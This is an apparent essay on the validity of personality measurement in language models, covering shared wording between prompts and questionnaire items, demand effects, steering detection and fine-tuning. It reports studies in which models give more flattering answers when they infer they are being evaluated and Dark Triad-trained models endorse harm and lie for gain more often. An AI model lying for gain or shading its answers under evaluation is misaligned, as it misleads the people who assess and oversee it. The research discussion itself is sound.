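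Personality was the exception, as similarity explained only 0.4% of the variance in the correlations among 5,332 business students who took a 60-item Big Five test. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a weak result, because developers of personality tests sometimes avoid synonyms on purpose and sample a wide range of behaviour. Personality questionnaires may still have the problem, because the algorithms of 2014 were crude and compared items only with one another. A prompt can paraphrase half the items in a scale even when the items do not paraphrase each other.

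Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) later took the theory further in *Measuring the menu, not the food*. They review a decade of such studies and argue that many relationships psychologists treat as discoveries follow from the meanings of their questions. In their example, a text algorithm gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80 to "It is raining" and 0.44 to "The sun is shining", so it can predict the results of a survey about lawns without anyone observing a lawn. But rain does wet lawns, and the algorithm presumably links the sentences because people who have seen this happen write about it. A high similarity between two sentences therefore does not rule out a causal relationship between the things they describe.

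In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) explain that ratings of someone as "joyful" and "jealous" might correlate because of common causes, direct effects of one characteristic on another, response styles, overlap in meaning, or the rater's liking for the person. Any mixture of these is possible, so finding that two items are near-synonyms does not rule out a common cause.

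When people rate synonymous statements about themselves, their ratings usually still reflect something real. A woman's ratings of "I am talkative" and "I talk a lot" agree because the phrases mean the same thing, but both also depend on how much she already talked before anyone gave her a questionnaire. A prompted model's ratings may reflect only the sentence in the prompt.

### Making the questions less obvious

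*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the role of wording directly. The researchers gave eight open models (4 to 235 billion parameters) a long and a short questionnaire on the Big Five and another pair on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. They also measured the probability each model assigned to five candidate replies to each of 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking, which showed which replies appeal to people with a given trait or value.

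They then ranked the traits and the values within each model. The long and short questionnaires produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.77 for traits and 0.74 for values. The rankings from the reply probabilities correlated with those from the questionnaires at only 0.11 to 0.31. The correlations varied widely between models, from −0.80 to 0.90 for the short Big Five questionnaire, partly because a ranking of five traits changes a lot when two of them swap places.

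Items that measure the same trait also received similar ratings. Grouping items by trait explained 49% of the variance in a model's ratings on the long Big Five questionnaire, where random grouping would explain 9%. For values, it explained 53%, compared with 23% by chance. Grouping by trait explained no more of the variance in the reply probabilities than chance would.

One objection is that the replies may be a poor measure of the traits. Song and colleagues checked this with the human data and found that people's questionnaire scores weakly predicted which replies they identified with. With the replies grouped by value, the human ratings showed more structure than expected by chance, but the models' probabilities did not. For the Big Five, the human ratings showed no significant structure either, so the missing structure in the models is informative about values but much less so about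 personality traits.

Song and colleagues tested whether models can tell what an item measures by pairing items with definitions of traits and values and asking the models whether each pair matched. They scored the answers with F₁, which is 1 if a model finds every match without false alarms. The average was 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. A simpler program that only compares sentence meanings matched 77% of the items on the long Big Five questionnaire to the right trait, so personality items are much more transparent than one might infer from the 0.4% from 2014.

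They then rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their subjects less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and "Is outgoing, sociable" became "leaves a party with three new phone numbers". Reverse-keyed items stayed reverse-keyed. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| Measure | Big Five, original | Big Five, rewritten | Values, original | Values, rewritten |
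|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by trait or value | 49% | 24% | 53% | 43% |
| Variance explained by chance | 9% | 9% | 23% | 23% |
| Recognition by models (F₁) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with ranking from replies | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Rewriting the questionnaires removed just over three-fifths of the consistency beyond chance for the Big Five, and consistency fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). For values, it removed about a third, and consistency fell in only five models (p = 0.078). The rewritten questionnaires still produced rankings of traits and values similar to those from the originals, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.72, respectively.

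Besides changing the vocabulary, the rewriting replaced general descriptions with specific behaviours. "Remains calm in tense situations" became "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off", which also depends on whether an alarm ever went off. Specific behaviours have more causes that other items don't share, so their loadings may be lower for people too. Giving the rewritten items to people would show how much of the fall in loadings comes from this. But if the new items had only been noisier, answers to them should have agreed less with the replies, and on average they agreed more. The obvious wording of the original items therefore probably produced some of their consistency.

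Explicit recognition of the traits does not seem to explain consistent answers, at least for the Big Five. The larger GPT-OSS model recognised the traits best (0.98) but gave the least consistent answers; trait explained only 15% of the variance. The smallest Gemma model recognised them worst (0.67) and gave the most consistent answers (79%). Similar wording may lead to similar ratings without the model recognising what the questionnaire measures.

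Training models to follow instructions may strengthen their response to obvious wording. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. On the original value items, the variance explained rose from 42% to 61%, but on the rewritten items it stayed at 45%. All four models showed this difference on the value items, but there was no such pattern for the Big Five.

### Personas described without the questionnaire's words

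The models in these comparisons answered without any attempt to change a trait. Song and colleagues also used persona prompts, which share almost no wording with the items. For instance, they told seven of the models, "You are 80 years old or older. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." Other prompts specified a gender, a political side or a level of education. They compared the resulting shifts in the ten values with real differences among 37,398 people in the European Social Survey. They measured agreement with the cosine, which is 1 if the model's values shift in the same direction as the human group's, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

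On average, the agreement was 0.60 for the long questionnaire on values, 0.47 for the short one and −0.03 for the replies. Simple word-matching cannot explain the questionnaire results, since "80 years old" is not a paraphrase of anything about tradition or security. The models must have used what they had learned about how older people see themselves. Relative to the spread among the ten values, the questionnaire shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences.

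The reply probabilities changed, but the changes had little to do with the persona. The agreement was −0.59 for the male persona and +0.62 for the female one. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so their average differences from that sample must point in exactly opposite directions. Both personas therefore moved the replies towards the values more typical of women. Perhaps any instruction to adopt a persona has a similar effect.

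Removing the words a prompt shares with the questionnaire does not guarantee that a change in the score will carry over to other behaviour. A model can have learned how a group of people answers questions, and this can affect its output only when it is asked such questions.

### A second questionnaire as a check

Another way to reduce overlap is to induce a trait with one questionnaire and measure it with another. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) started from 826 copies of a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire that GPT-4o had filled in for an earlier study. They gave each copy to five models, all now several generations old, and asked them to describe a person who would answer that way. The models then answered the same questionnaire in the role of that person.

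The new scores were close to the originals, but some of the descriptions nearly repeated the questions. One item is "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", and a model described a character named Alex who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". Alex's answer to that item therefore shows only that the model can find the answer in the description it wrote.

Amidei and colleagues therefore gave the characters a second questionnaire, the same 44-item Big Five one that Song and colleagues rewrote. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the model, and neuroticism scores at 0.70 to 0.93. Amidei and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had embedded the traits more deeply than the surface similarity of the descriptions would suggest.

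However, the second questionnaire overlaps with the first. The first includes "Are you a talkative person?", "Are you a worrier?" and "Would you call yourself a nervous person?" The second includes "is talkative", "worries a lot" and "gets nervous easily". A description copied from the first questionnaire would therefore contain many of the answers to the second.

The high correlations were also easy to obtain because the original copies had such extreme scores. Extraversion scores could range from 0 to 6, with an average of 2.26 and a standard deviation of 2.79. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is about 2.91, so most of the copies must have had the lowest or the highest possible score. A model could get a correlation near 1 just by distinguishing complete introverts from complete extraverts.

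The first questionnaire also measures psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, which has no direct counterpart in the Big Five. Amidei and colleagues expected people high on it to be less agreeable. The correlation between psychoticism and agreeableness was close to zero in four of the models and +0.44 in the fifth. The psychoticism scale is fairly unreliable, which lowers all its correlations, but it still correlated with openness at 0.50 to 0.71. The questionnaires thus agreed most where their items covered the same things in similar words.

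In a further experiment, Amidei and colleagues changed the completed copies to give every character the maximum neuroticism or psychoticism score. This is closer to an intervention on a trait, but they measured the result only with the questionnaire they had altered. With neuroticism at its maximum, three of the models produced characters who averaged 5.9 to 6.0 out of 6, which copying alone could explain.

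Shared wording could not explain the change in the characters' demographics. When psychoticism was at its maximum, the share of characters that GPT-4o described as non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 3% to 97%. No questionnaire item mentions gender, and Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking gender to psychoticism in this way. They suspect that the change reflects a harmful stereotype. The models evidently drew on associations far beyond the questionnaire's wording, but this change is hardly evidence that they represented the trait accurately.

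### A program that only compares sentences

Replacing the language model with a program that only compares sentences is a direct way to find out how much shared wording can explain. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) did this in *LLMs as survey respondents*, where the task was to predict people's missing survey answers. They tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on surveys about automated vehicles (500 respondents) and light electric vehicles (426 respondents), revealing 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers.

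The comparison programs turned each possible answer into a sentence, such as a statement that the respondent agrees automated cars would be useful. They then represented the sentences as vectors and chose the answer closest in meaning to a sentence the respondent had already endorsed. In earlier work, a similar program had reproduced 40% of the covariance among people's answers to the survey on automated vehicles.

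On that survey, all three language models beat both programs however many answers they had. On the other survey, their advantage was smaller. With 20% of the answers, no model did significantly better than the programs, and with 80% only Gemini did. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl note that the data on automated vehicles are public, so the models may have been trained on them or on similar surveys. They also suggest that the models relied on general similarity of meaning when they had little other information.

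The program is a useful baseline for persona experiments, although equal accuracy does not prove that it works in the same way as a language model. A researcher can give it the prompt "you are talkative" and have it rate each extraversion item. If the program reproduces the language model's changes item by item, the researcher need not suppose that the prompt changed a trait. If the language model's ratings also change on items where the program's do not, similarity of wording, at least as the program measures it, does not fully explain the changes.

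### Crossing overlap with loading

The strongest test would use items whose similarity and loading vary independently. Suppose the prompt is "you are talkative" and the questionnaire has the following four items. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns show the change in each rating, in standard deviations.

| Item | Loading | Similarity | Trait only | Wording only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
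| "I talk a lot" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "I feel at ease in a room full of strangers" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "I talk to myself when I am alone" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "I wear bright colours" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average change is 0.5 in all three cases, so the scale score cannot distinguish them. Only the two middle items distinguish them, and ordinary questionnaires lack items of that kind.

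With several dozen items, a researcher could fit the regression

Δᵢ = a + βλᵢ + γsᵢ + eᵢ

Here a is any general rise in agreement, β is the change in the trait, γ is the effect of wording and eᵢ is whatever remains. Ratings of reverse-keyed items are not flipped, so these items have negative loadings and usually negative similarities. In the study of schooling and intelligence, allowing a separate direct effect on every test left too many unknowns to estimate. The wording explanation avoids this problem because all its direct effects depend on a single number, γ.

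The hardest part is measuring similarity. A program that rates "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot" as very similar would give reverse-keyed items the wrong sign, so the researcher has to correct for negation. A narrow measure that counts only shared words will miss synonyms, and some of the wording effect will end up in β. A broader measure that also counts associations, as in the example of rain and wet lawns, will link "talkative" with parties because talkative people go to them, and some of the trait's effect will end up in γ. Running the analysis with both measures would give a rough range for β.

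Estimating the loadings from characters described with trait adjectives could also make the test circular. It is safer to estimate them from people, or from characters described only by their jobs and hobbies.

Changing the prompt is often easier than finding unusual items. A researcher could describe the same level of extraversion in ten ways, some using the words of one item and some the words of another. Each item's loading then stays the same while its similarity to the prompt varies. If agreement with "I talk a lot" rises much more after "you are talkative" than after "you leave every party with new friends", and agreement with an item about parties rises much more after the second prompt, the difference must come largely from the wording.

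A researcher could also test for shared wording with the 44 pairs of items that Song and colleagues wrote, by giving a model the same persona prompt for both items in a pair and comparing how much its answers change for the original, such as "is talkative", and for the rewritten version. If only the answers to the originals changed, shared wording would be the obvious explanation. If the answers to both versions changed in proportion to the items' loadings, shared wording could not be the main explanation. The same comparison would work after fine-tuning or activation steering, where the training examples or the texts used to find a trait direction can share wording with the items even though the prompt does not.

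## Answering as the experimenter seems to want

A respondent can often work out how a questionnaire is related to the text before it, even if the two share no words. Someone who watches a sad film and then answers questions about sadness will probably guess that the film was supposed to make them sadder, and may answer accordingly. Psychologists call the resulting change in answers a demand effect.

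### The good subject

The idea comes largely from Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others who had agreed to take part in an experiment were told to do the same and typically asked "Where?" In informal trials with three or four people per group, participants spent hours adding rows of random digits, even when the instructions told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces.

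Orne concluded that participants want to be "good subjects" and help the study succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called the cues they use demand characteristics. These include rumours about the research, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. If people take the same test before and after some treatment, any student can tell that the researcher expects a change.

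In one of his experiments, participants in two groups each spent four hours alone, without a watch, in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation. The other had no button and believed it was a control group. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although neither had undergone sensory deprivation.

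Ben-Zion and colleagues' anxiety experiment on GPT-4 resembles Orne's example of a test given before and after a treatment. A good subject who felt nothing would also have reported more anxiety after a traumatic story and less after a relaxation exercise.

### How large the effects are in people

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects than Orne's examples suggest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how much people change their behaviour when told what the researchers want. About 19,000 online participants each did one of eleven tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some were told that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would, and others that they were expected to give less. The two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger message, that giving more (or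 less) would do the researchers a favour, produced an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. This did not increase the effects in the hypothesized direction. Some participants were also offered 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company. Many people could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it, so inattention may explain part of the result.

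Other recent work also finds little cause for concern. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports results from 2,254 people. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave strong, opposite signals to the two groups they were comparing, as dishonest researchers might. They could not eliminate or reverse any of four well-known effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to handle the problem.

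But the effect can be large in particular experiments even when the average is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that explicit cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89, so in some experiments people may do the opposite of what the researcher seems to want.

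These numbers are a poor guide to language models. A model is less likely than a bored survey respondent to miss a sentence in its context. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to work out what a user wants from an incomplete request. A model can therefore show a demand effect because it has learned to give the kind of answer the situation seems to call for, even if it has no wish to please anyone.

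### A request as the common cause

Suppose a model infers a request to show high extraversion. Let D be the strength of the inferred request and κᵢ the extent to which item i responds to it. If the intervention affects the answers only by changing D, its effect on each item is

Δᵢ = κᵢΔD

This has the same form as the effect of a trait, λᵢΔη. The request is a single variable that affects every item, so it is also a common cause of the answers. Its effect passes the proportionality test if κᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, which depends on how much the model has learned about extraverts.

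The four items in the earlier example have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5. A model complying crudely might move every answer 0.6 standard deviations towards the extraverted end. The ratios of effect to loading would then be 0.75, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and a large enough experiment would detect that they differ. A model that has learned more about personality could instead change each answer in proportion to its loading, which would make the ratios equal and its compliance harder to distinguish from the effect of a trait.

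Even the crude respondent would pass VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test without loadings, provided that each condition conveyed the same request at a different strength.

To solve this problem, a researcher has to change what the model is likely to infer about the experiment's purpose, or measure the trait where nobody seems to be asking about it. Analyzing the same answers more closely cannot solve it.

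### Demand, word matching and role-play

Suppose a model reads a story about a lively party and then agrees more strongly with "I feel at ease in a room full of strangers". This is a demand effect if the model infers from the story and the questionnaire together that the experimenter expects extraverted answers, and answers accordingly. If the story also contained the phrase "a room full of strangers", the model might simply have matched the words, which it could do without recognizing the experiment. If a prompt had told the model to answer as the story's outgoing narrator, it would be following an explicit instruction to play a role.

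A researcher could help separate these explanations by adding a note that the story should make no difference to the answers. The note should change the answers little if the model only matches words or plays the role it was given, but it should shrink the story's effect if the model answers as the experimenter seems to want.

With a prompt like "you are extremely outgoing", the experimenter has already stated what they want, so experimenter demand adds little to the explanation of the model's answers. Demand matters more for interventions that name no trait, such as a story or further training on ordinary conversations.

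### Making a good impression

Most evidence on models concerns social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish this from demand, since the most flattering answer may not support the researcher's hypothesis. However, both can depend on recognising a test.

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models gave more favourable answers to Big Five questionnaires, with higher extraversion and lower neuroticism, when they could infer that someone was evaluating them. According to *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, the shift was larger in the more recent models that Salecha and colleagues tested. The tested models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now long outdated.

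Okada and Furukawa (2026) found the same general problem in a more recent study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models personas with known trait profiles, and all nine showed a large bias towards desirable answers on ordinary agreement scales. They then built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair measured different traits but were about equally desirable, and the model had to say which it preferred and how strongly. This greatly reduced the bias, and the answers still largely matched the intended profiles, though the balance between reducing bias and matching the profiles varied from model to model.

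Social desirability does not necessarily create a false effect of an intervention. As de Quidt and colleagues show for demand, the observed difference between two conditions has three parts:

observed effect = true effect + bias with the intervention − bias without it

If a model exaggerates its extraversion by half a point in both conditions, the exaggeration cancels out, but it distorts the result if the intervention changes how much the model exaggerates, for example by making the questionnaire look more like a test.

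### Noticing a change to the activations

Activation steering could produce demand effects even though it puts no instruction in the context. A model that detected the added vector and identified what it represented would have a cue about the experimenter's purpose. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models can learn to detect an added vector and identify what it represents.

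They made a vector for each of several hundred concepts, such as London, by comparing a model's activations on a request to talk about the concept with those on 152 neutral words. They then fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and, if so, which concept it represented. The training examples also included random vectors, cases with no vector, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

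On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best of the seven models detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported a vector when none had been added.

The seven models learned this ability from the fine-tuning, before which they detected between 0.0% and 8.1% of the vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also describe two studies of models without such training. Lindsey (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models could detect added vectors, but not reliably. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found much the same in open models, along with signs of detection in the middle layers that the final layers suppressed. So a model's activations may contain information about the steering even when it reports noticing nothing. It is unknown whether such information affects questionnaire answers.

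Demand is therefore a less plausible explanation for the answers of an ordinary steered model than for those of a prompted one. The vectors in these experiments also represented concepts such as "London", and a model that can detect those may not recognise a push towards extraversion. The trained models detected vectors computed by other methods only when these pointed in a similar direction to the ones used in training.

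Detection also depends on the strength of the steering. In one trained model, the detection rate was close to zero when the researchers multiplied the vector by less than 1, but exceeded 90% when they multiplied it by 2. Weak steering may therefore be safer, if it still changes the answers.

Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. When the researchers used vectors to push five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the difference arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones remained fluent.

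A steered model could also infer the experiment's purpose without detecting the steering vector. If it answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, it can read its enthusiastic answers to the first few items and answer the rest similarly.

### Hiding the purpose

Psychologists often disguise the aim of a study with a cover task. A researcher testing a language model could scatter the extraversion items among questions about grammar or travel, and tell the model that the study is about writing style. The disguise might fail, because published questionnaires are probably in many models' training data, and the models that Song and colleagues tested could usually tell which trait an item measured. Cover material can also affect the answers directly. A passage about travel might make a model sound more adventurous, so both conditions need the same material.

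Asking one item per conversation is easy, and it removes two cues: the dozens of similar statements and the model's own earlier answers. It helps less when the intervention is a prompt, since the prompt has to appear in every conversation. A model that reads a party story followed by "I am the life of the party" may infer the purpose from that one item. The method works better with fine-tuning or steering, especially if the training data never name the trait.

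### Asking the model to guess

Researchers can also ask participants what they think the study is about. Orne warned that this often fails with people because of a "pact of ignorance": participants know that guessing the hypothesis might spoil their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data. Orne recommended starting with open questions and not accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

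After the questionnaire, the researcher can ask a separate copy of the model what the hypothesis is, so the question cannot affect the ratings. If the model never guesses the hypothesis, demand becomes less likely, although the suppressed signals that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found are a reason for caution. A correct guess is weak evidence of demand. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, 33% of people who were given no hint picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and they did not show reliably larger effects.

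Orne suggested a more revealing control, in which people who have not had the treatment behave as if they had. In his hypnosis research, people who could not be hypnotised pretended to be and fooled experienced hypnotists. For steering, researchers could describe the experiment to an unaltered copy of the model and ask it to answer as though it had been steered towards extraversion. If its answers change in a different pattern from the steered model's, simple compliance is a poor explanation for the steered model's answers. If the patterns match, compliance could explain the result, but so could a real change in the trait, because the unaltered model might correctly predict how higher extraversion would change the answers.

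### Signalling the opposite hypothesis

De Quidt and colleagues tell participants openly that the experimenter wants a higher or a lower answer, instead of hiding the study's purpose. They assume that this explicit signal is at least as strong as any hidden cue. The answers under the two signals should then lie on either side of the answer a person would give without considering the experimenter's wishes.

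Suppose researchers want to know whether a party story raises a model's extraversion score, compared with a neutral text of the same length. In some runs, they add a note that they expect higher ratings than usual after this text, and in others a note that they expect lower ones. The table gives invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Text | No signal | "Higher" signal | "Lower" signal |
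|---|---|---|---|
| Party story | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Neutral text | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Without a signal, the story raises the score by 0.7. Under the assumption, the smallest possible effect is the score for the story with the "lower" signal minus the score for the neutral text with the "higher" signal, which is 3.6 − 3.3 = 0.3. The largest is the score for the story with the "higher" signal minus the score for the neutral text with the "lower" signal, which is 4.1 − 3.1 = 1.0. The effect without demand is therefore between 0.3 and 1.0, so demand alone cannot explain the 0.7 rise.

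Another check is to give both groups the same signal, which makes their beliefs about the experiment's purpose more alike. The effect is 0.8 when both groups get the "higher" signal and 0.5 when they get the "lower" one, fairly close to the original 0.7 in each case.

De Quidt and colleagues did this calculation for people who pressed keys for ten minutes, with or without performance pay. Pay raised effort by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the weak signals and by 0.23 to 1.21 with the strong ones, so both ranges exclude zero.

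A model might respond far more strongly to the signals. If they moved the story's score to 4.7 and 2.4, and the neutral text's to 4.3 and 2.1, the bounds would run from 2.4 − 4.3 = −1.9 to 4.7 − 2.1 = 2.6. Because these bounds include zero, the method could not rule out demand as the cause of the original effect, though this would not show that demand had produced it.

Dividing the bounds for each item by its loading combines this method with the proportionality test. Suppose the effect on an item with a loading of 0.8 lies between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations. To explain this effect, the trait must have risen by 0.5 to 1.5. A second item, with a loading of 0.4 and an effect between 0.1 and 0.5, gives a range of 0.25 to 1.25. These ranges overlap, so the same rise in the trait could explain both effects. A third item, with a loading of 0.6 and an effect between −0.1 and 0.2, gives a range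 of −0.17 to 0.33. This range does not overlap with the first, so a single cause cannot explain all three effects, even after allowing for demand. A real experiment would also have to allow for sampling error.

The method depends on two assumptions. The researcher can partly check one of them, that signals move answers in the direction they indicate. If they do, scores without a signal should lie between the scores with the two signals, as they do in the table. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task before and after a strong signal, about 65% changed their behaviour as requested, 30% did not change it and 5% did the opposite.

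The other assumption, that the explicit signal is stronger than the hidden cue, can't be tested directly. It is doubtful for persona prompts, since a polite note about expected ratings probably affects the answers less than "you are extremely outgoing" does. The note must also change only the apparent hypothesis. A model might read "we expect lower ratings" as an instruction to play a shy character, and the bounds would then measure how far it follows instructions. The bounds are most useful for interventions that don't tell the model how to behave.

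### Outcomes that do not reveal the trait

The remaining remedy is to measure the trait without hinting at it. The paired statements that Okada and Furukawa used reduce flattering answers, but they don't hide the trait being measured. A model that has inferred a request for extraversion can still choose the more extraverted statement in every pair.

Indirect questions can produce different answers from direct ones. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes work by Ye and colleagues (2025) in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but revealed them in response to indirect prompts set in a context. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) uses a more indirect test, in which the respondent makes up stories about pictures. The trait under study is much harder to guess from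 a request to explain a picture than from "I am the life of the party." But someone has to score the stories, ideally without knowing which model received the intervention.

Ordinary tasks would also work. A researcher could ask a steered model to plan a free Saturday for itself as a character in a story, then count how many of the activities involve other people. The researcher could also have the model rate the user on the same items. If the model were merely giving sociable answers to everything, it would rate the user as more extraverted too.

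A task with a less obvious connection to a trait may also have a weaker one. If steering raises the questionnaire score but the Saturday plans stay the same, the questionnaire result may come from demand, or the plans may depend very little on extraversion. Giving the same task to people whose extraversion is known would show how strongly the plans normally depend on it, and therefore how large a change to expect.

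## Training a trait into the weights

A fine-tuned model, unlike a prompted one, can take the questionnaire with no instruction about the trait in its context. The training examples also don't have to name the trait or resemble the questionnaire items. If a model learns to react to a late bus like someone with little self-confidence, and then also describes its abilities differently, it cannot have taken the new description from its context.

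Some studies lose this advantage because their training examples closely paraphrase the test items, or because the researchers name the trait again when they test. Training can also change how a model uses a rating scale, whatever the items are about.

### Training on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on extreme answers to personality questionnaires. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). In each training example, the model was asked how it would respond to a statement, and the answer given was either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. The training sets had 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. Half of the answers in each set were "strongly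 agree", so the models could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

The researchers also trained a "light" version for each trait, with every answer reversed, as well as dark and light versions for all three traits together. They did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now outdated. They then gave the resulting 56 models a different questionnaire, the 27-item Short Dark Triad. The table shows average scores on its 1-to-5 scale, with the change from the untrained models in parentheses.

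| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |

All three kinds of training raised psychopathy scores most, so only psychopathic training changed its own scale more than the other scales. This comparison is slightly unfair, because psychopathy started lowest and had the most room to rise. Comparing the three kinds of training on each scale avoids this problem. Machiavellian training had the largest effect on Machiavellianism, and narcissistic training on narcissism, but by only 0.26 and 0.09 points. Machiavellian training also raised psychopathy more than psychopathic training did, perhaps partly because OpenAI's usage rules blocked 20 of the psychopathy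 statements for its four models.

The training therefore mostly raised something the three scales share. The three traits are also correlated in people, and psychologists often attribute this to a common "dark core" of selfishness and disregard for others. In a model, the shared element could equally be a tendency to agree with unflattering statements.

The Short Dark Triad overlaps in meaning with the training sets, though Lulla and colleagues point out that it shares no items with them and conclude that the models generalised instead of memorising. The narcissism training had models reject "When people compliment me I sometimes get embarrassed", and the Short Dark Triad also has an item about being embarrassed by compliments. The models trained for narcissism also gave higher self-ratings for understanding other people's emotions (4.16, up from 3.62). Lulla and colleagues note that this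 matches a trend among narcissistic people, but the training had also taught these models to reject "People are sometimes hard to understand."

The moral dilemmas are further from the training data. Some describe a harmful act that no common moral theory would justify. Untrained models endorsed the harm in 22% of these cases, compared with 54% after Machiavellian training, 50% after psychopathic training and 40% after narcissistic training. In dilemmas where the harm would serve a greater good, endorsement rose from 50% to between 68% and 71%. A model damaged by training might answer at random and endorse about half of the acts, which would explain the first result but not the second. All three groups of trained models also lied for gain more often, in 1.4 to 1.6 of three opportunities, up from 1.0.

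The light models were trained on the same statements in the same format and averaged 1.89 on the Short Dark Triad, so the format alone did not raise the dark models' scores. But no model was trained on neutral statements, so the experiment does not show how this kind of training affects answers in general. The training files also included a standing instruction to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". Lulla and colleagues do not say whether they kept it during testing. If they did, the experiment combined fine-tuning with a prompt.

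### Essays and whole profiles

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, used training material that looks much less like a questionnaire. They trained five models on about 1,650 personal essays whose writers had been classified as high or low on each of the Big Five traits. Four had 2 to 8 billion parameters and the fifth was GPT-3.5, so all were weak by current standards. Some versions learned to write the essays, while others learned to prefer an essay that matched a requested profile over one that did not.

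Five traits with two levels each make 32 possible profiles. Rajput and colleagues asked the models to answer a Big Five questionnaire with each profile in turn, and counted a success only if all five scores were on the correct side of the midpoint. Random guessing would succeed on one profile of the 32 on average. No trained model succeeded on more than three, and Gemma-7B had succeeded on three before any training. Adding half of the questionnaire to the training data did not help.

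The same models did much better on single traits, with results close to the roughly 60–80% accuracy that Rajput and colleagues give for earlier studies. If a model gets each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right in 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of cases, or two or three of the 32 profiles. At 80% accuracy it would get ten or eleven. The total of three is therefore about what 60% accuracy on each trait would produce. Whole profiles are the right standard for someone who wants to simulate a particular person, but they are too strict a test of whether training changed one trait.

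The study also provides little evidence about the effect of training alone, because the test prompts told the model to answer as if it were "positive in openness" and so on. It measures whether writing essays helps a model follow a persona prompt.

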